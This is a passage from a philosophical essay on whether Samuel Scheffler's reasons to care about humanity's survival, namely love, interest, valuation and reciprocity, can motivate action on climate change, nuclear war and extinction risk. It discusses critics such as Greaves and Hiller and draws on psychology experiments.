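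That explanation is incomplete, because the value of the family rug cannot explain why its owner has more reason to look after it than to look after equally fine rugs. Attachments can therefore be a source of reasons as well as a sign that we have recognized some. If love of humanity works the same way, it gives people a reason to protect this species and its history beyond the value they would find in any equally good civilization. Greaves's complaint is a good objection to Scheffler when he is addressing someone without this attachment. He can offer that person only the weaker reasons that come from humanity's being worth valuing, which don't depend on attachment and are much closer to Greaves's own.

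### What the reasons weigh beside moral ones

Meijers and Wolters are more sympathetic, but they doubt that Scheffler's reasons carry much weight. They compare these reasons with non-moral reasons for people in rich countries to end global poverty, which no doubt exist but are "relatively trivial" next to the badness and wrongness of poverty itself. They think many writers on future generations similarly start from the thought that bringing about widespread misery would be bad or wrong. The comparison works well for the flooded delta but is less convincing for extinction, which need not leave anyone in misery, and where the moral reason depends on a disputed axiology. Attachment-based reasons might not be trivial there, and Meijers and Wolters call them a "second line of defence" in case the puzzles about population are never solved.

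They also suspect that Scheffler relies on an axiology of his own. He allows that there may be attachment-independent reasons to extend the chain of generations under conditions of human flourishing. This seems to imply a ranking on which a world where humanity flourishes is better than one where it doesn't, though perhaps one that ignores how many people there are. Scheffler could accept this without giving up much. A ranking that ignores numbers does not lead to the repugnant conclusion, and it would be enough to condemn both extinction and a ruined climate. But it would narrow his disagreement with the utilitarians to *which* axiology we need, and it would not help us choose between ten billion flourishing people and one billion.

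Their most constructive suggestion is that his reasons might support duties of justice to people now alive. If justice requires us to protect one another's ability to live by our own conceptions of a good life, and if many of those conceptions depend on there being future generations, we owe it to our contemporaries to look after the future. This avoids the non-identity problem, because the people we would wrong already exist. A government that risked nuclear war could wrong a living medical researcher by endangering her life's work as well as her. However, the duty would not protect people in 2500 from a disaster too remote to affect the point of anything we do now, and contemporaries whose plans don't depend on successors would have no claim of this kind.

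### One chance in a billion

The following example shows the difference in scale, though every figure in it except Greaves's 10¹⁶ is invented. Suppose a laboratory technician can give up a free afternoon to recheck the seals on a freezer. This would cut by one in a billion the chance that an engineered virus will soon make everyone infertile, so that humanity dies out without anyone dying early.

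She has forty years left, and judges that spending them in a world without children would be as bad for her as losing twenty of them. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving twenty years is worth about six-tenths of a second, so on prudential grounds she should keep her afternoon. Scheffler would accept that she has this stake, but not that it determines how strong her reason to recheck the seals is. She may love humanity, and we don't act for the things we love only because of what we would gain from their survival. Yet he offers no way to tell how strong a reason her love gives her to remove so small a risk, and few parents would give up an afternoon to spare a child a one-in-a-billion danger.

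On Greaves's figures, the same afternoon saves ten million lives in expectation. Scheffler would accept that beneficence gives the technician some reason to act, but he would deny that her reasons to care about humanity consist mainly in that total or depend on finding the right axiology to calculate it. If she learned that humanity would never leave the Earth, and the estimate of future lives fell from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴, the expected benefit would drop to a hundred thousand lives, but her love of humanity would presumably not change.

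The answer also changes if she counts only people who are already alive. Suppose all eight billion have the same stake as she does. The expected benefit is then 160 years of good life, or about two lifetimes. That is far less than ten million lives, but still far more than the afternoon she would give up. So she does not need to settle the dispute between Scheffler and Greaves to know that she should check the freezer, provided she cares about her contemporaries as well as herself.

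## Whether these reasons could move people to act on catastrophic risks

Scheffler offers his reasons partly to make up the motivational deficit. To do that, they have to be strong enough to compete with the burdens of acting now, and they have to apply to the disasters that are likely to happen, most of which would not end humanity.

### Our own survival and the survival of strangers

The best evidence that these reasons are strong is a comparison Scheffler drew in the 2012 lectures. People know that everyone now alive will be dead before long, and many are terrified of dying, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis and most people still find their activities worthwhile. Yet Scheffler expects we would regard the infertility scenario as a catastrophe, although nobody in it dies any sooner. He concludes that in some respects the existence of people we do not know "matters more to us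 than our own survival".

Inevitability alone may not explain why we are calm about our own deaths. The last generation would know that extinction was inevitable too, and Scheffler doubts that this would console them. He also thinks they would not despair merely because they had grown up expecting humanity to continue. People who had always known they were the last would, in his view, fare no better, and might never gain confidence in the value of what they did. He also points out that most people who don't believe in heaven lead full lives.

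Scheffler then limits his conclusion to the claim that we *depend* more on humanity's survival than on our own, not that we are more motivated to secure it. A commuter can depend on a bridge every day without ever thinking of paying for its upkeep. Scheffler hopes that people who recognize their dependence will become more determined to act, but he says only that "perhaps" they will.

Scheffler does describe one choice in which he thinks the motive would also be stronger. You can die sooner and have humanity survive, or live longer as the only human being left. Scheffler would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but he admits that this is largely because life alone would seem worthless to him. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant in which you live to a ripe old age among other people and humanity perishes when you do. That removes the loneliness, but everyone else still dies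 early. A better test would offer you twenty extra years of life if you agreed to make everyone infertile. Many people would surely refuse, though some would do so because they thought accepting was monstrous, which is a moral motive and not one of Scheffler's four.

### Hiller's objection

Avram Hiller, a philosopher at Portland State University, argues in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) that Scheffler's comparison between humanity's survival and our own is fallacious. He first separates two things we might want. One is that future generations continue indefinitely. The other is that we and our contemporaries live for as long as we now expect humanity to last. At present we expect to have successors but not to live on ourselves, and we don't consider this a catastrophe. In the infertility scenario we would have neither. Scheffler infers from our horror at that scenario that we care more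 about having successors than about living on.

Hiller shows what the inference assumes by assigning illustrative numbers to three of the four possible worlds. Each number represents how much we value that world.

| | Successors continue | No successors |
|---|---|---|
| We live on indefinitely | 11,000 | no value given |
| We live a normal span | 10,000 | 100 |

Starting from the best world, we lose 1,000 units when we become mortal and then another 9,900 when we lose our successors. We can infer from this that successors are worth almost ten times as much to us as our own indefinite survival only if the value of having both goods is the sum of their separate values, which Hiller calls the additive assumption.

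He refutes that assumption with a story about a woman crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having all the fruit is worth 110 to her, having only one kind is worth 100, and having none is worth 0 because she dies. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, the apples seem to be worth only 10 and the oranges 100. If she loses the oranges first, the values are reversed. Either kind would keep her alive, so whichever she loses last seems to be worth more.

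The same could be true of survival. Suppose the world missing from the table, in which we live on without successors, is worth 10,500. Then losing our successors first would reduce the value by only 500, and becoming mortal afterwards would reduce it by 10,400. Scheffler's evidence is compatible with this, because he considers losing successors only after we are already mortal.

One might reply that fruit is only a means to staying alive, whereas we value people for their own sake. Hiller answers that this distinction, if anything, counts against Scheffler. We would not mourn if one set of future people were replaced by an equally large and happy one, but nobody can replace the particular people we love now. He proposes two fairer tests. In the first, both goods are secure and a malevolent deity forces us to give up one. In the second, a kind deity offers one of them to a world that had always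 expected to have neither. Hiller suspects that most people would choose their own continued lives in both cases, but he leaves this for social scientists to test.

Hiller is right that Scheffler has not shown that we value our successors more than our own survival, if that means we would choose their survival over ours. But it doesn't follow that we have little motive to protect them. Hiller considers the reply that, since we can't be immortal, only our concern for successors given that we will die matters in practice. He rejects it because we may care much less about future people at a deeper level, in which case we "shouldn't be very motivated" to help them. That inference seems hasty. A woman who has already lost her apples has good reason to guard her oranges, even if she preferred the apples. If humanity's future is part of what makes mortality bearable, that is a form of the dependence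 Scheffler describes.

Hiller's other argument is a stronger objection to the motivational claim. He discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and explains that leaving them would have bothered him all day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that it would have bothered Lincoln only if he already cared about the pigs. Hiller adds that Lincoln might also have told his driver to avoid struggling animals in future, or happily taken a pill to stop caring about them. He thinks many of us metaphorically take such a pill by immersing ourselves in our phones, jobs and families. A person distressed by the thought of extinction can work to prevent it, but thinking about something else is much easier.

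Scheffler expects us to reject a drug that would give us a false belief in humanity's future. But people who refuse to be deceived may still prefer not to be reminded of the truth. Hiller also takes the way we treat the climate as evidence that we don't care deeply about future people. That evidence is weaker, because people who care a great deal may still leave the sacrifices to others.

### Disasters that humanity would survive

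Even if the prospect of extinction would move people, climate change is very unlikely to cause it. The UN Environment Programme's October 2026 assessment projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), also describing the assessment, reports that warming will pass 1.5°C whatever governments do now. In the most favourable scenario, it peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C in the middle of the century. This would require cutting emissions by 45 per cent by 2035, but existing pledges amount to cuts of 11–15 per cent. People would live differently in each of these futures, but humanity would survive in all of them.

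The case for preventing warming must therefore rest mostly on Scheffler's condition that later generations should be able to flourish. Reasons of love easily support this condition, because anyone who loves humanity wants it to do well. Reasons of interest are much weaker for warming than in the infertility scenario. A cancer researcher's work would still be worthwhile in a world 2.8°C warmer, since people there will still get cancer. The same is true of most science, scholarship and engineering, and some of it will become more useful. Only projects that warming would defeat, such as restoring a coral reef or protecting an old coastal city, give their participants a strong reason of interest to prevent it.

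Reasons of valuation fit climate change best. In 2012, Scheffler observed that many people want their groups and traditions to outlast them. He thought this helps them feel at home in the future, which becomes "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Warming threatens particular places and ways of life long before it threatens the species. A woman on a low-lying atoll may have good grounds to think that humanity will survive but her island's way of life will not. Her reason to want emissions cut is as strong as any that Scheffler describes. But it is a reason to protect her own people's future, and someone who values only the traditions of a rich inland city will have a much weaker reason of this kind.

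If future people help us simply by existing and giving our work a point, then people in a damaged world do as much for us as people in a good one and get less in return. Anyone who accepts this kind of reciprocity should find that unfair. But it gives no further reason to act to someone who doubts that reciprocity works this way, since warming doesn't reduce what we receive from future people.

A large nuclear war would come closer to the cases Scheffler imagines. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study commissioned by the US Congress, sets out four scenarios, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the land quickly, and changes in ocean temperature might persist for decades after the smoke had cleared. The study committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive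 fallout, and did not connect its scenarios to particular outcomes. It stressed that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the fires, the climate and society.

Brian Toon, one of the scientists who first described nuclear winter, writes in the abstract for CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a lecture at Stanford, that nuclear explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people. The environmental changes and social breakdown that followed could kill ten times as many, approaching the world's population, though he says this is much harder to predict.

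If a few hundred million people survived such a war, the chain of generations would continue, but most reasons of interest would fail because the institutions they depend on, such as laboratories, libraries and orchestras, would probably not last. In *Humanity’s collective future animates environmentalism*, a response to a lecture by Scheffler at Princeton, Robert Socolow (2013), a physicist who works on climate change, similarly admits that he would value human continuity less if he knew that all science would cease by 2100, even if people went on flourishing. So Scheffler's reasons favour preserving the means of recovery as well as preventing war. Someone who shared them might pay for food reserves, seed banks and copies of scientific records in places likely to escape the worst effects. Fear for their own lives already gives people a strong motive to avoid the war, but hardly any motive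 to help survivors rebuild a century later.

An engineered pandemic that killed everyone, one of the dangers Greaves adds to Scheffler's two, would engage all four reasons. Lawrence Crocker, another commentator on Scheffler, asks whether the reasons would be satisfied if AI replaced us but carried on human culture. Reasons of valuation might be, at least for someone who cared about music or mathematics and not about who practised it, but love of humanity would not. In 2012 Scheffler discussed nonhuman persons of a new species, without mentioning AI, and thought that any consolation they offered would depend heavily on how their history was related to ours.

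### How long humanity must last

Scheffler thinks that to keep our equanimity we need humanity to survive for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die, but not forever. In the lectures he discusses a scene from Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if it were due soon after his death.

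Scheffler is not sure that we have any *reason* for drawing the line there. He guesses that we don't know how to think about billions of years, because we judge what matters on a much smaller scale. This makes his view psychologically plausible, but it also means that the motive weakens over the same periods that give Greaves's case from scale its enormous numbers. Someone who felt secure about the next few thousand years might not be moved at all by a threat to the million years after that.

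Socolow describes how confused practical thinking about such periods already is. When regulators planned the disposal of nuclear waste, they took their time frame from plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,100 years, and committed substantial resources to preventing cancers tens of thousands of years from now. But the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. If that risk stays constant, the chance that anyone will be alive after 24,100 years is about one in 30 billion, so the regulators' efforts to protect people that far ahead will almost certainly protect nobody. Socolow adds that economists would probably have accepted an annual risk of one in a million just as readily. At that rate, the chance that humanity will have died out by then is only about one in forty.

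The choice of figure matters less to someone with Scheffler's reasons. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century. Cutting the risk to a tenth of that would raise the chance to 99 per cent. A researcher who wants her work to matter to her successors has reason to want that improvement even if she has no view about the year 26,000, but she has much less reason to care how deep the plutonium is buried.

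Socolow asked Scheffler for help with these decisions, including how much we should care about six metres of sea-level rise by 2500 compared with one metre by 2100. Scheffler's remark about equanimity doesn't answer this, because it describes when people start to worry, not what they owe to those who live later. Socolow himself suggests that our concern should fade as we lose the ability to imagine what people will want. He pictures a granddaughter of his grandson who has seventeen identical children and likes to spend years at a time underground in the desert. He is glad that she will exist and doesn't want to injure her, but he can't tell what she would count as an injury. This uncertainty is a good reason to be modest about designing distant people's lives, but a much weaker justification for flooding their coasts, since nearly anyone would count that as an injury.

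### What experiments have found

Whether people have the attitudes Scheffler describes is partly an empirical question. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a related question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British universities. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction. But most saw a bigger difference between the first and second outcomes than between the second and third. In the main British comparison, only about a quarter judged extinction uniquely bad, meaning they saw the second difference as bigger.

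The researchers then gave other groups different versions of the question. When the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, much as in the infertility scenario, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to nearly half. It was also about half when the researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when they said that humanity would otherwise have a utopian future.

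These results support Scheffler's suspicion that horror at people's deaths hides our concern about the loss of later generations. They also suggest that people care about whether their successors will flourish. But even in the sterilization version, no clear majority thought that the end of humanity was uniquely bad. The study did not test his central prediction, that people would lose confidence in the value of their own activities, and participants did not have to give anything up.

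Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber did measure giving, in *How Will I Be Remembered?* (2015). They asked some of their American participants to write a short essay about how they would like future generations to remember them. Everyone could then donate part of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity, and those who had written the essay gave more. The result fits older psychological research on what Erik Erikson called generativity, a concern for later generations that he thought grows stronger in later life. But wanting a good reputation after death is not the same as wanting humanity to flourish. Hiller defends the link between them, arguing that nobody would care about a legacy without caring to some extent about the people who inherit it. That may be true, but someone could want people in 2100 to admire them without caring about anyone alive in 2200.

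A much larger experiment is less encouraging. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read as an adult, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This increased support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent, more than any other intervention. But none of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

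The child who will read the letter is already alive, so the experiment tests concern for the next few decades rather than for future generations in Scheffler's restricted sense. If people won't spend a few more minutes on a dull task even for a child they know and love, they seem unlikely to do so for strangers born after 2130. The effect on policy support may matter more, because governments decide how much carbon an economy emits and how many warheads a country keeps. A voter also gives up far less by supporting a treaty for the sake of distant generations than by planting the trees herself.
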